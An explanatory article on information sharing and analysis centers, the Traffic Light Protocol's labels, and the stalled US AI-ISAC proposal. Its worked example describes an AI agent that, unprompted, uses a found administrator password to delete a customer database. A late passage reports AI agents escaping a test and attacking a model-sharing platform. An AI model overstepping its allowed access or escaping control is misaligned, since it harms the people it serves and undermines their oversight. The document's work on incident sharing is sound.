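# Information sharing and analysis centers and the Traffic Light Protocol for AI incident data

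## What is an information sharing and analysis center?

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organisation that collects, analyses and shares data about threats, usually for a single industry. Banks, hospitals, electricity companies and American state and local governments each have one. When a member is targeted by a cyberattack, it sends the center what it has learned about the attackers. Staff check the report, remove the member's name and share the report with the other members, who use it to protect themselves. The material is usually confidential, and members mark it with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share it. In July 2025 the US government proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence, the AI-ISAC.

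### Origins

The idea of an information sharing and analysis center dates from a May 1998 white paper (Clinton Administration, 1998) on Presidential Decision Directive 63. The directive was an order on protecting critical infrastructure, meaning the power, banking, telephone, transport and water systems that the economy and the government cannot do without. Attackers would probably target private companies as well as government offices. The administration wanted to avoid new regulation where it could, so it preferred that companies take part voluntarily.

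Federal officials were therefore to "strongly encourage" the owners of infrastructure to create an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The ISAC would gather and analyse companies' reports, remove whatever was too sensitive to pass on, and send the result to industry and to a warning center at the FBI. It would also pass the FBI center's warnings to industry. The government left the design to the companies but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model. On that model, an ISAC would have technical experts, baseline statistics and a library of past cases, but no role in regulation or law enforcement.

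FS-ISAC, the financial sector's center, now describes the directive as a call for every sector to set up its own organisation. The white paper is vaguer, describing one center in its passage on the ISAC but allowing for several elsewhere. Industry set up separate centers by sector.

The drafters also treated accidents inconsistently. They listed equipment failures, human error and weather among the dangers to infrastructure, alongside physical and cyber attacks. But the national goal they set was protection from "intentional acts", and the FBI center's job was to warn of intentional threats, so their remedy mostly left out accidents.

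Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers launched FS-ISAC in October 1999 as the first organisation of its kind, according to *FS-ISAC at Twenty*, an anniversary piece on the trade blog Security Boulevard. NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on telecommunications, recorded that the existing National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications took on the same role for telephone companies in early 2000. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the centers added physical threats to their work. The National Council of ISACs, which dates from 2003, coordinates the centers and now has 28 member organisations.

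The council describes what its members deliver as "all-hazards" information, which covers more than hacking. FS-ISAC also invites its members to submit lessons learned from cyber, fraud and physical incidents. In principle, this leaves some room for accidents, but the centers' day-to-day systems mostly handle traces of attackers.

### Who joins, who pays and who stays out

Most centers are private non-profits governed by their members. FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes a board of directors elected by its members. Full membership in FS-ISAC is open to regulated financial firms and financial trade associations, and members come from more than 70 countries. Companies that sell security products can take part on separate terms, without access to the members' alert platform or chat.

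Members pay according to their size. Health-ISAC charges $2,400 a year to an organisation with revenue below $100 million and $30,000 to one with revenue of $10 billion to $15 billion. Larger organisations pay more, but all members get the same benefits. FS-ISAC sets its fees by industry and by assets, revenue or assets under management, and its benefits depend on the membership tier. Some members get the machine-readable feed of warnings as part of their dues, while others pay extra for it. A US bank or credit union with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only the warnings that FS-ISAC considers critical to the whole sector.

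Government funding has been the exception among ISACs. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC for state and local governments, and CIS's *Election Security Spotlight* once described it and its elections counterpart as the only ISACs with yearly funding from Congress. That arrangement has ended. On March 6, 2025, the federal government cancelled its funding for ten categories of work, including threat analysis and the distribution of warnings. CIS paid for the affected services itself for some months, then moved the center to membership fees. According to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, a town that does not pay can still get finished reports about two weeks after members do, security advisories typically within 72 hours of the members' email, and technical data that comes from open sources or that analysts no longer see in members' active cases.

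An ISAC depends on what its members choose to send, unlike a regulator, which can order a company to report and punish it for what comes to light. FS-ISAC keeps regulators and supervisors out of its members' channels, with a narrow exception for authorised staff who need the information for a purpose such as protecting the regulator's own systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, where FS-ISAC staff check that anonymous submissions don't reveal the sender. FS-ISAC works with government security agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and passes their warnings to its members. It gives those agencies information from a member only with that member's explicit permission.

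Unlike an ISAC, a company's own response team works inside one company, where it finds the infected machine, disconnects it, works out how the intruder got in and restores the system. The ISAC relies on the findings of such teams. The two roles sometimes overlap, since CIS also offers its paying members incident response and forensic services. FS-ISAC's help during a crisis consists more of discussion. Its *Incident Response* mentions unrecorded, invitation-only calls among the members whom an incident concerns.

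### The path of a warning

Suppose an employee at a mid-sized bank opens an emailed invoice that contains malware, and the infected computer starts contacting an unfamiliar server for instructions. The bank's response team notices the traffic and records the server's internet address, the email's sender and subject line, and the file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that can be used to identify it.

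Each of these is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack that others can search for or block. In its 2016 guide to threat information sharing, NIST, the US standards institute, uses "indicator" for signs that an attack is about to start, is under way or may already have succeeded.

The next steps vary by center. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, which took effect in 2022, the bank posts its report on the members' platform or sends it directly to the center's analysts. If the bank omits the TLP label, FS-ISAC treats the report as AMBER, one of the stricter labels. Software verifies the sender's identity, extracts the indicators and compares them with earlier reports and outside threat databases. An analyst assesses the report and prepares an alert that describes the threat, rates its severity and recommends what to do. The alert names the bank only if the bank has explicitly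 agreed.

Senders do much of the work of removing sensitive information from reports. CI-ISAC's *CI ISAC Info Sharing Guidelines* (2024) describe a similar process at an Australian center, where staff validate a report and add context before sharing it with everyone else. Members must leave out personal data, card numbers and confidential company information when they submit a report.

The alert then goes out to groups of members by tier, region or shared interest, and those with an automated feed receive the indicators directly in their systems. At another bank, a firewall blocks any connection to the server's address without anyone having to read the alert. If the bank's staff do read it, they can also search old network logs for the address, and a match may reveal an intrusion they had missed. Their investigation may turn up another server, which they report in turn. Warnings can also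 reach other industries through daily and weekly calls between the centers' operations staff, which the National Council of ISACs' *About NCI* describes.

### Why the data works for a stranger

The bank that blocks the address knows nothing about the bank that reported it, including its size, which mail filter failed, who opened the invoice or how much money went missing. It doesn't need these details, because the server is as dangerous to it as it was to the victim. NIST, borrowing a phrase from Tony Sager of CIS, says sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

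An indicator that takes a lot of skilled work to find can be used with very little effort. In *Indicators of Compromise*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document, Paine (2023) estimates that a single indicator may protect thousands of organisations once shared. A small manufacturer with basic security and no analysts can still block an address that another organisation has identified.

An address alone is not much use, though, as Paine also warns. The server behind it may belong to an innocent company that still does ordinary business on it, in which case a defender might prefer to log the traffic rather than block it. To decide, the defender wants to know which attacker uses the address, at what stage of an attack, when it was last seen in use and how long that use is likely to continue. All of this is information about the attacker, so a center can remove the victim from a report and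 keep most of the report's value.

NIST points out that recipients may have less confidence in an anonymous report and may be unable to tell whether two such reports come from two victims or one. A center that knows who sent the reports can partly make up for this, since its analysts can check the reports and count the victims on members' behalf.

Indicators also go stale, some much faster than others. Paine uses a ranking that security specialists call the Pyramid of Pain, which orders traces by how much trouble an attacker has in changing them. Applied to the invoice, it looks like this, from the easiest to change to the hardest:

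| Trace | In the invoice attack | What the attacker must do to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Fingerprint of the attachment | Recompile the code or make a trivial change to the file |
| Internet address | Location of the server | Move to another address or find a new provider |
| Domain name | Name under which the malware finds the server | Register another plausible name |
| Network or host artefact | Rhythm in which the malware contacts the server | Change how the malware behaves |
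| Tool | The malware itself | Build or obtain other software |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The whole method of the attack | Work out a new way to attack |

Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe an attacker's behaviour at increasing levels of detail. In the example, the tactic is to get into the bank through its staff. The technique is to send false invoices containing malware to people who can authorise payments, and the procedure is the exact sequence of steps, including the email's wording and the malware's settings. A description of the method stays useful for much longer than a hash, which identifies one exact file and becomes worthless as soon as the attacker alters it. But the description takes defenders far more effort to establish, and they can't load it into a firewall. Someone at the receiving bank has to read it and consider whether its accounts staff would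 open such an email.

NIST illustrates the value of this slower kind of information with an invented retailer. Thieves steal millions of card numbers from the retailer, which tells its customers but releases no details of how the thieves got in. Over the following weeks, several other retailers suffer breaches by the same methods. They could have used a description of those methods without learning anything about the first retailer's finances, its staff or why its defences failed.

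Organizations share indicators and TTPs because they expect an attacker to try the same thing on somebody else. Some AI incidents fit that expectation, such as when an intruder uses a stolen password to copy a trained AI model from its developer's servers. But an incident may have no attacker, as when an AI agent told to clear old files from a company's server also deletes the customer records without anyone tricking it into doing so.

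The theft is an attack on AI, and it may leave addresses and hashes that an existing ISAC could already process. The deletion is an AI failure with no attacker and no address to block, but other companies that run the same agent could lose their records in the same way and would want to know about it. Anyone who designs an AI-ISAC must decide whether a channel built to warn of attackers can also carry lessons from such failures.

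## What does the Traffic Light Protocol let a recipient do?

The National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Center, a British government body, created the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. The protocol gradually spread around the world. In 2015, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that deal with cyberattacks, began turning it into a single standard. FIRST published version 1.0 in 2016 and version 2.0, which is still current, in August 2022.

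### The labels

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* is only three pages long. It defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Whom a recipient may tell | When a sender may use it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | Acting on the information would seriously endanger the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | The sender wants AMBER without the clients |
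| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | Recipients need help to act on the information, but it could do damage outside the organisations involved |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers and partner organisations in the recipient's community, though not through public channels | The information would make the wider community more aware of a problem |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone, subject to copyright | The information carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

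An engineer who receives a report labeled RED can't show it to her manager, and any RED information she hears in a meeting must stay among the people who were there. People who received the same information may discuss it with one another whatever its label, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022).

The labels restrict disclosure, so recipients still have some freedom to act on the information. CISA notes that a company may use AMBER+STRICT information to protect its subsidiaries without sharing it with them. For example, if the company runs the subsidiaries' firewalls, it can block a dangerous server on all of them without telling the subsidiaries why.

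### Organisations, clients and communities

How far an AMBER or GREEN report can travel depends on three words that FIRST defines separately.

FIRST defines an "organization" as a group whose members formally belong to it and follow its common policies, and says this can be as broad as all the members of an information sharing organization. On that definition, an AMBER+STRICT report sent to an ISAC could arguably go to every member. Under CISA's narrower reading, the staff who manage an ISAC may pass an AMBER report to the members if the sender addressed it to the ISAC, but they must get the sender's permission before passing on an AMBER+STRICT report. An ordinary member who receives an AMBER report can't forward it to other members unless they are that member's clients and need to know.

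"Clients" are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. A security company that monitors a hospital's network can therefore warn the hospital about something it learned under AMBER. But if the hospital receives an AMBER report, CISA says the hospital must ask the sender before showing the report to the security company.

CISA also tells anyone who forwards an AMBER report to a client to relabel it AMBER+STRICT. If the security company forgot to do this, the hospital could pass the report to its own clients. If the hospital could also pass it to its other security providers under the same label, those providers could give it to all their customers, who would have clients and providers of their own. CISA objects that AMBER would then amount to GREEN.

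A "community" is a group with common goals, practices and informal trust relationships, and it may include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country. Senders can define the community, but if they don't, FIRST tells recipients to assume the "cybersecurity/defense community". CISA writes "cyber defense" instead, which suggests that "defense" here does not refer to the military.

The centers don't all follow these definitions. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* still calls the most open label WHITE, the name that CLEAR replaced in 2022, and has no AMBER+STRICT. Its members may show AMBER information to service providers who are under contract to keep it confidential, but the definition doesn't mention clients. CISA's reading is nearly the reverse, since it allows AMBER information to go to clients but not to suppliers. CI-ISAC, the Australian center, lets a member give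 AMBER information to a supplier only if the supplier has signed a non-disclosure agreement with the center or is also a member.

The meaning of GREEN also varies. Health-ISAC gives police forces, government agencies and other ISACs as examples of partners who may receive GREEN information. CI-ISAC's rules define its community as the center, its members and partners, their employees and agents, and several advisory groups. A company that sends the same GREEN report to both centers may be allowing quite different people to read it.

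### What a sender can add

FIRST makes the sender responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. The label must appear directly before the information in an email or chat message, and at the top and bottom of every page in a document.

The sender may also add restrictions, which recipients must obey. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows needs the sender's explicit permission. CISA suggests getting it by asking about each report as it arrives, making a standing agreement with the sender, or asking the sender to write the permission into the report as a caveat. One of CISA's sample caveats lets the recipient inform its parent company but bars the parent from telling its other subsidiaries without explicit permission.

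FIRST has no rule for information that arrives without a label, so how far a recipient may share it depends on whose rules apply. Under CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol* (2022), listeners assume that unlabelled information in a conversation is CLEAR and may repeat it to anyone. Health-ISAC and FS-ISAC treat unmarked information as AMBER, which restricts sharing. RH-ISAC, the retail industry's center, does the same on its platforms and at its meetings, according to its *Code of Conduct*.

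### What the labels don't control

FIRST says TLP is not a formal classification scheme, though its labels look a little like the "secret" stamp on a government document. FIRST also didn't design it to set licensing terms or rules on handling and encryption. A recipient could keep an AMBER report on an unencrypted laptop without breaking FIRST's standard, although many centers would object under their own rules.

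TLP doesn't require recipients to hide the sender's name either. FIRST contrasts it with the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. A sender who wants both protections has to ask for both. Luxembourg's response center, CIRCL, has an extra tag for this, described in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, which forbids recipients from revealing where the information came from.

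FIRST also does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws. A public body may still have to release an AMBER report under those laws, and the sender can't prevent that by choosing RED. CISA says the same about other laws, including the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which protects some of the information companies share and requires federal agencies to share it with one another.

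The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits US agencies to following the markings on cybersecurity information that people share voluntarily, "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". When the Office of the National Cyber Director announced the guidance in *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships* (2024), it acknowledged that the government had to be clearer about how it handled such information, and gave trust as the reason. The commitment is a useful statement of intent for a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure, but it would be unwise to rely on it as a guarantee.

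### Who enforces them

CISA describes TLP as not legally binding. If a company ignores the label on a report from a stranger with whom it has no agreement, it risks little under TLP itself, though the stranger will probably not send it another report.

The labels have more force inside an ISAC because members accept them when they join. FS-ISAC makes its operating rules part of the membership agreement, and the restrictions on AMBER and RED continue to apply after a member leaves. Disputes go to binding arbitration in New York, Paris or Singapore, depending on where the parties are based. Neither side may normally disclose that an arbitration took place, so outsiders can't tell how often members accuse each other of leaking.

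Health-ISAC relies more on exclusion. Under its *Code of Conduct*, someone who mishandles labelled information may lose access and have to leave an event immediately. The center can also end a company's membership, report the offender to their employer or refer the matter to the police.

CI-ISAC's board can also expel a member, but the center's rules explicitly do not form a contract under which one member could sue another for damages. Under the rules, if a member suspects that a breach of its own systems has exposed confidential material from the center, it has 30 days to assess what happened and report it, including the labels on any material that may have been exposed. The center then warns any member whose sensitive information was involved, while trying to conceal which member had the leak.

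These sanctions depend on someone noticing the violation, and a sender may never find out that a recipient repeated an AMBER report in conversation. A court order may also force disclosure by a recipient who wants to comply with the protocol. In that case, FS-ISAC asks for advance notice, where the law allows it, so that those affected can try to limit the disclosure.

### Rules on use

A sender may care what recipients do with a report as well as whom they tell. *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, criticizes TLP for answering only one question, "Who may I share this with?" FIRST developed a second system, the Information Exchange Policy (IEP), to address some others.

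*Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* (MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo, 2019) lists a few settings that a sender attaches to a report, usually in machine-readable form. One is a TLP label. The others cover whether recipients must encrypt the report when they forward it, whether they may name the sender or resell the information, and what action they may take.

The setting for permitted actions has five levels. At the strictest, recipients should read the report but not act on it. At the second, they must contact the sender before acting. The third allows actions visible only inside the recipient's network, such as a search of old logs. The fourth also allows indirect action outside the network if the attackers in the report can't see it. The fifth allows any action.

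Another IEP setting covers notifying victims. Suppose a company receives an AMBER report and recognises from it that a third company has also suffered a break-in. Under TLP alone, the recipient can't warn the third company unless that company is its client. Under IEP, the sender can permit recipients to give an affected company only the parts of the report that concern it.

With IEP, a sender can also release information in stages, because each policy has a start and an end date. A report could be RED until the end of March and GREEN from April. If the dates overlap by mistake, a default policy applies in the meantime. It makes the report RED and bars recipients from naming the sender or notifying victims.

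These settings would help with AI incidents, but they don't quite fit. The levels of action mostly concern whether attackers will notice that defenders have detected them. A company that reports its own agent's mistake has no attacker to worry about and is more likely to fear what a competitor will do with the report. The third level forbids any action that third parties can see, so it would stop the competitor from quoting the report in a sales pitch but still let recipients fix the agents they use internally. It wouldn't stop the competitor from studying the report in private to plan its own products. IEP lets the sender link to a separate agreement with more precise terms, but it is not itself a legal agreement. MacDonald and colleagues leave any penalties to whoever builds IEP into a wider system.

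Some membership rules restrict use more directly. Health-ISAC members may use what they receive only for their own internal security purposes. That wording would suit a warning about an intruder, but it is less clear that a hospital could use an incident report to make its scheduling agent more reliable if nobody regards the agent's mistakes as a security problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has its own rules on permitted use.

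### Would the labels reach the people an AI failure concerns?

FIRST wrote its definitions for security teams and did not mention AI. Applying them to an AI failure therefore requires interpretation, and a center could reasonably disagree with the literal reading given here.

If a developer labels a report GREEN without defining the community, recipients can share it with the cybersecurity community. That may leave out some safety researchers, who study why AI systems behave in ways their developers didn't intend. A safety researcher who also works on security probably belongs to that community, but one who studies how training shapes a model's behaviour probably doesn't, even though the report may be about that. The developer can include both by adding a line that defines the community as people who build, run or study AI agents. CISA already recommends adding a definition, though its concern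 is that GREEN information will travel too far. Even with that line, the researchers couldn't publish the report, since GREEN excludes public channels.

AMBER lets a recipient share information with its clients, which FIRST defines as those who receive cybersecurity services. A developer may therefore be unable to use it to warn deployers, the companies that use the developer's model in their own business, because they buy a model rather than a cybersecurity service. The developer might argue that it does provide such a service because it monitors customers' accounts for intruders, but that argument is stronger for a cloud company with a security business than for a small developer that sells access to a model.

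Version 1.0 of the protocol would have handled this better. As reprinted in CISA's guide, it allowed AMBER information to be shared with "clients or customers" who needed it to protect themselves, and a deployer is plainly a customer. By defining "clients" more precisely for security teams in the later version, FIRST seems to have left out most of the people an AI developer would want to warn.

Sharing information with a supplier is similarly difficult. A deployer may hear under AMBER that another deployer's agent has misbehaved and want to ask the developer whether its own agent has the same fault. On CISA's reading, it needs the original sender's permission first, because the developer is its supplier. Under GREEN, CISA does let recipients inform organisations that provide services to them, again on the assumption that "community", when undefined, means the cybersecurity community.

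The users of an AI system are the hardest to reach. Someone who chats with a company's assistant, or whose records an agent deletes, usually doesn't receive cybersecurity services from the developer or belong to a professional community that GREEN would cover. In practice, only a CLEAR report will reach them unless the sender adds a caveat or contacts them directly. The sender is always free to do so because the label restricts only recipients.

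### One report, five labels

Most of these problems shrink if the sender stops treating a report as one document. Suppose a freight company tells an AI agent to free up space on a server by deleting files more than two years old. Those files turn out to be small, so the agent looks for something else to delete, finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to remove the customer database. Nobody attacked the company or tricked the agent. The company restores most of the records from a backup and decides to tell the model's developer and a sharing center whose members build and run AI agents.

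It could divide the report like this:

| Part | Label | Who may learn it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's name and a contact | RED | Two analysts at the center and one engineer at the developer | Ask questions, and avoid counting the same case twice |
| Transcripts of the agent's instructions and actions, without names or passwords | AMBER+STRICT | Staff at the developer who need them | Reproduce the failure and check the company's explanation |
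| Cause: the agent put the space target above the age limit and used a password it had found | AMBER, with permission to tell customers who run agents | The center's members and those customers | Check whether their own agents could do the same |
| Remedy: an account with access to one folder, human approval for large deletions, and backups the agent can't reach | GREEN, for people who build, run or study AI agents | Developers, deployers and researchers, whether or not they belong to the center | Change their settings, or test whether the remedy works |
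| Public summary: an agent deleted customer records outside its task, and the company restored most of them | CLEAR | Anyone, including the freight company's customers | Ask their own suppliers what their agents can delete |

The company sends the transcripts directly to the developer, since the center would need permission to forward them. It keeps the cause labelled AMBER because somebody could plant a password to provoke the same behaviour. Once the developer has changed the model, the company might relabel the cause GREEN.

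Separate files are safer than one file with five labels. FIRST allows a sender to mark where each label begins and ends, but a busy recipient may forward the whole document without removing the restricted pages.

Now suppose the company's lawyers see the name and the transcripts and mark the whole report RED, so it reaches only three people. The engineer at the developer can't show the transcripts to the colleagues who would have to change the model, and the analysts can't write an alert. Other companies keep running agents that can read administrators' passwords. Researchers can't count the case or test the remedy, and the freight company's customers hear about it only if the company tells them separately. The recipients can ask for permission to share more, but each request goes back to the same lawyers.

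Forgetting the label would do less damage. A center with FS-ISAC's default would treat the report as AMBER and remove the company's name, so members would learn the cause and the remedy. The public and researchers outside the center would still learn nothing.

Dividing the report creates its own problems. Members who receive the cause without the transcripts have to trust the company's account of why its agent misbehaved, which may be wrong. Anyone who reads the remedy can also guess a good deal about the cause. And if few freight companies use such agents, the public summary may be enough to identify this one. MacDonald and colleagues warn that even with their setting for anonymous senders, readers may work out the source from the information itself.

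## What did the United States propose in 2025, and what became of it?

As far as public reports show, the US government had not created the AI-ISAC by mid-November 2026, more than a year after proposing it. In the meantime it set up an advisory framework for infrastructure companies, a clearinghouse for software flaws and a White House task force on AI. None of these is an ISAC, though each covers some of what an AI-ISAC might have done.

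### One sentence in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies, on July 23, 2025. The plan proposed the AI-ISAC in a single sentence. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The AI-ISAC would help critical infrastructure sectors share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" with one another. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, would lead it in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models at NIST, and the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House.

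The administration left out most of what a company would want to know before joining, including who could become a member, who would pay and who would see the reports. It also put a government department in charge, whereas members govern most existing ISACs. This might deter companies, because CISA, which is part of that department, was also preparing a regulation on cyber incident reporting. FS-ISAC avoids this problem by keeping regulators out of its members' channels.

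The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC not tied to a specific sector. That makes some sense for AI, because a bank and a hospital can run the same model. An attack that works on one may work on the other, and neither industry's center would necessarily notice the connection.

The administration explained what it meant by a threat just before it made the proposal. It warned that companies using AI expose their AI systems to adversaries, and gave two examples. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it. The administration also wanted sensitive AI systems to detect "performance shifts", which can happen without an attacker, but it didn't connect this to the center.

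A different heading was more relevant to accidents. Under it, the administration recommended preparing for the possibility that AI "systems fail". NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards and equipment covered AI. CISA was to revise its response playbooks, and agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their AI and privacy officials. The only recommendation on sharing under this heading was about vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses someone could exploit.

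A hospital whose scheduling agent failed by accident might therefore get help from a better-prepared response team. But the administration addressed information sharing and AI failures in separate recommendations, so nothing in them would give the hospital a way to tell other hospitals what went wrong.

### A draft memo with no timeline

The fullest official account of the center's progress comes from Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity. On February 3, 2026, he told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He also said that officials were still looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership of the center, six months after the plan.

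Andersen didn't want to duplicate what companies had already built. At the same event, he also said that a poor design might lead the industry to create "a separate, parallel group" later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These worries conflict somewhat, because a center that adds too little would be redundant, but companies might avoid one that requires too much of them.

Reporters didn't agree on what the center would share. Cybersecurity Dive expected warnings about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Nextgov's list also included "incident reports tied to AI systems", which could cover an AI agent's mistake. Both were describing a center that didn't exist, and only Nextgov's description clearly goes beyond the wording of the plan.

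Staff shortages may have slowed the work. When the plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive warned that layoffs at CISA could make it harder for the agency to manage such a project, and in February Andersen said that CISA was trying to replace staff it had lost. Some large technology companies also hesitated to hand over sensitive information when the Office of the National Cyber Director sent them questions about AI, cybersecurity and information sharing in the spring of 2026, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

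CISA published its CISA 2030 strategy in October. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) describes plans to coordinate the security of new technologies, including "superintelligence" and quantum computing, but doesn't mention an AI-ISAC. A news summary could easily omit a small project, so this is weak evidence that CISA has abandoned the AI-ISAC. The agency has promised an implementation plan within 180 days, which would be a natural place to revive or drop the center.

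### ANCHOR-CI

While the memo circulated, CISA was also rebuilding the framework through which it consults infrastructure companies. The old one, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), dated from 2006. DHS terminated it with a notice on March 12, 2025, according to CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the abrupt decision alarmed the companies that had relied on it.

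The replacement came more than 15 months later, on July 1, 2026, when CyberScoop reported a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA manages the framework and appoints members from industry, trade associations, state and local governments and elsewhere. ANCHOR-CI has separate councils for official infrastructure sectors, industries and regions. A fourth kind, the cross-sector council, deals with emerging threats such as cyberattacks and newly discovered software flaws, according to CyberScoop's reporting before the notice appeared.

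A cross-sector council could presumably take up AI. Andersen had said in February that the new framework would let CISA convene working groups on particular topics, such as industrial control technology and undersea cables. But the councils' job is to advise DHS. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, describes a structure for recommendations, coordination and the exchange of best practices, with an initial term of two years that the DHS secretary can extend. A council could discuss why AI agents delete records and recommend a remedy, whereas an ISAC has analysts who can warn other members the day after they receive a case.

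Participants also have less protection than before, at least on paper. Key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws, which helps keep them confidential. But the notice omits the liability protections that companies had under CIPAC, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government needed to address the legal exposure that stops companies from discussing sensitive incidents. If hospitals are nervous about describing a break-in by criminals, they will probably be at least as reluctant to describe harm that their own software caused.

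### Gold Eagle

The government moved faster on software vulnerabilities. In June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a collaboration between AI developers and providers of essential services, and the White House announced it in July. According to the Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, new AI models can find large numbers of software flaws, and officials feared that attackers would use the models against banks, hospitals and energy networks before anyone had repaired the flaws.

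The resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, operates under Executive Order 14409, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Participation is voluntary.

Suppose three companies use AI models to examine the same hospital software, and all find the same flaw. Gold Eagle receives the three reports, checks that the flaw is real and merges the duplicates, so the software's maker doesn't have to sort through many AI-generated reports that may describe the same problem. Gold Eagle then discloses the flaw through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA uses to coordinate such disclosures. The maker writes a fix, and Gold Eagle helps distribute it to hospitals, prioritizing the most urgent fixes.

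Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds, mostly in ordinary software, not reports of what an AI system did. According to Mondaq's article, companies should keep using the existing channels to report a cybersecurity incident in progress. The freight company whose agent deleted the customer database would have little to report to Gold Eagle, because the agent used a password it had found rather than a software flaw.

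Still, Gold Eagle is some evidence that the government can set up a sharing arrangement quickly when it wants to. The government announced it within about a month of the order, while the AI-ISAC had been pending for a year. The subject probably helped, because a flaw in someone else's software is less embarrassing to report than one's own failure, and the recipient knows what to do with the information.

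### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group will coordinate the federal government's engagement with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups. The announcement did not include CISA, which already works with many of the same organisations.

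Nearly a month later, CISA was still missing. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA's absence from the public discussions doesn't prove that the White House formally excluded it, and the agency still manages ANCHOR-CI and helps run Gold Eagle. But DHS was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, and the task force now coordinates the relationships the center would need, with no visible role for CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency.

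The task force met on November 12. According to the broadcaster CNA, members discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks and how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 Act, which protects some of this sharing, was due to expire the following month.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The administration was under pressure to act because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several developers, including OpenAI, later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them. US guidance issued in October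 already addressed such control incidents.

"Safety incidents" is a broader term than "AI-security threat information" and could include failures without an attacker. But a reporting standard differs from a sharing center because an agency could file a developer's report without telling other developers about the incident. CNA's account of the meeting doesn't make clear who would receive the reports or whether anyone would pass on the lessons, and it doesn't mention an AI-ISAC.

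### Does AI need its own center?

The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, thinks the government didn't need to propose a separate ISAC for AI. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published after the plan's release, it argues that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal". Attackers also use phishing and customised malware, and nobody has built an ISAC for either. A center is useful partly because it looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first.

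The IT-ISAC adds that the government can already share what it knows about AI threats. The IT-ISAC discusses these threats in its technical committee and special interest groups, and other centers do the same. Each industry's center also knows how an attack is likely to affect its own members. With a separate AI center, a bank could receive two alerts about the same AI-written phishing email, one of them less useful because it came from people who know little about banks.

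CISA already had its own voluntary route for reporting at least some AI incidents. Six months before the plan, CISA (2025) published a playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook covers how to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, what protections apply and what CISA does with the information.

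The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it for members and government attention. But its argument is persuasive for attacks that use AI. A bank defends against a phishing email in much the same way whether a criminal wrote it himself or used a chatbot.

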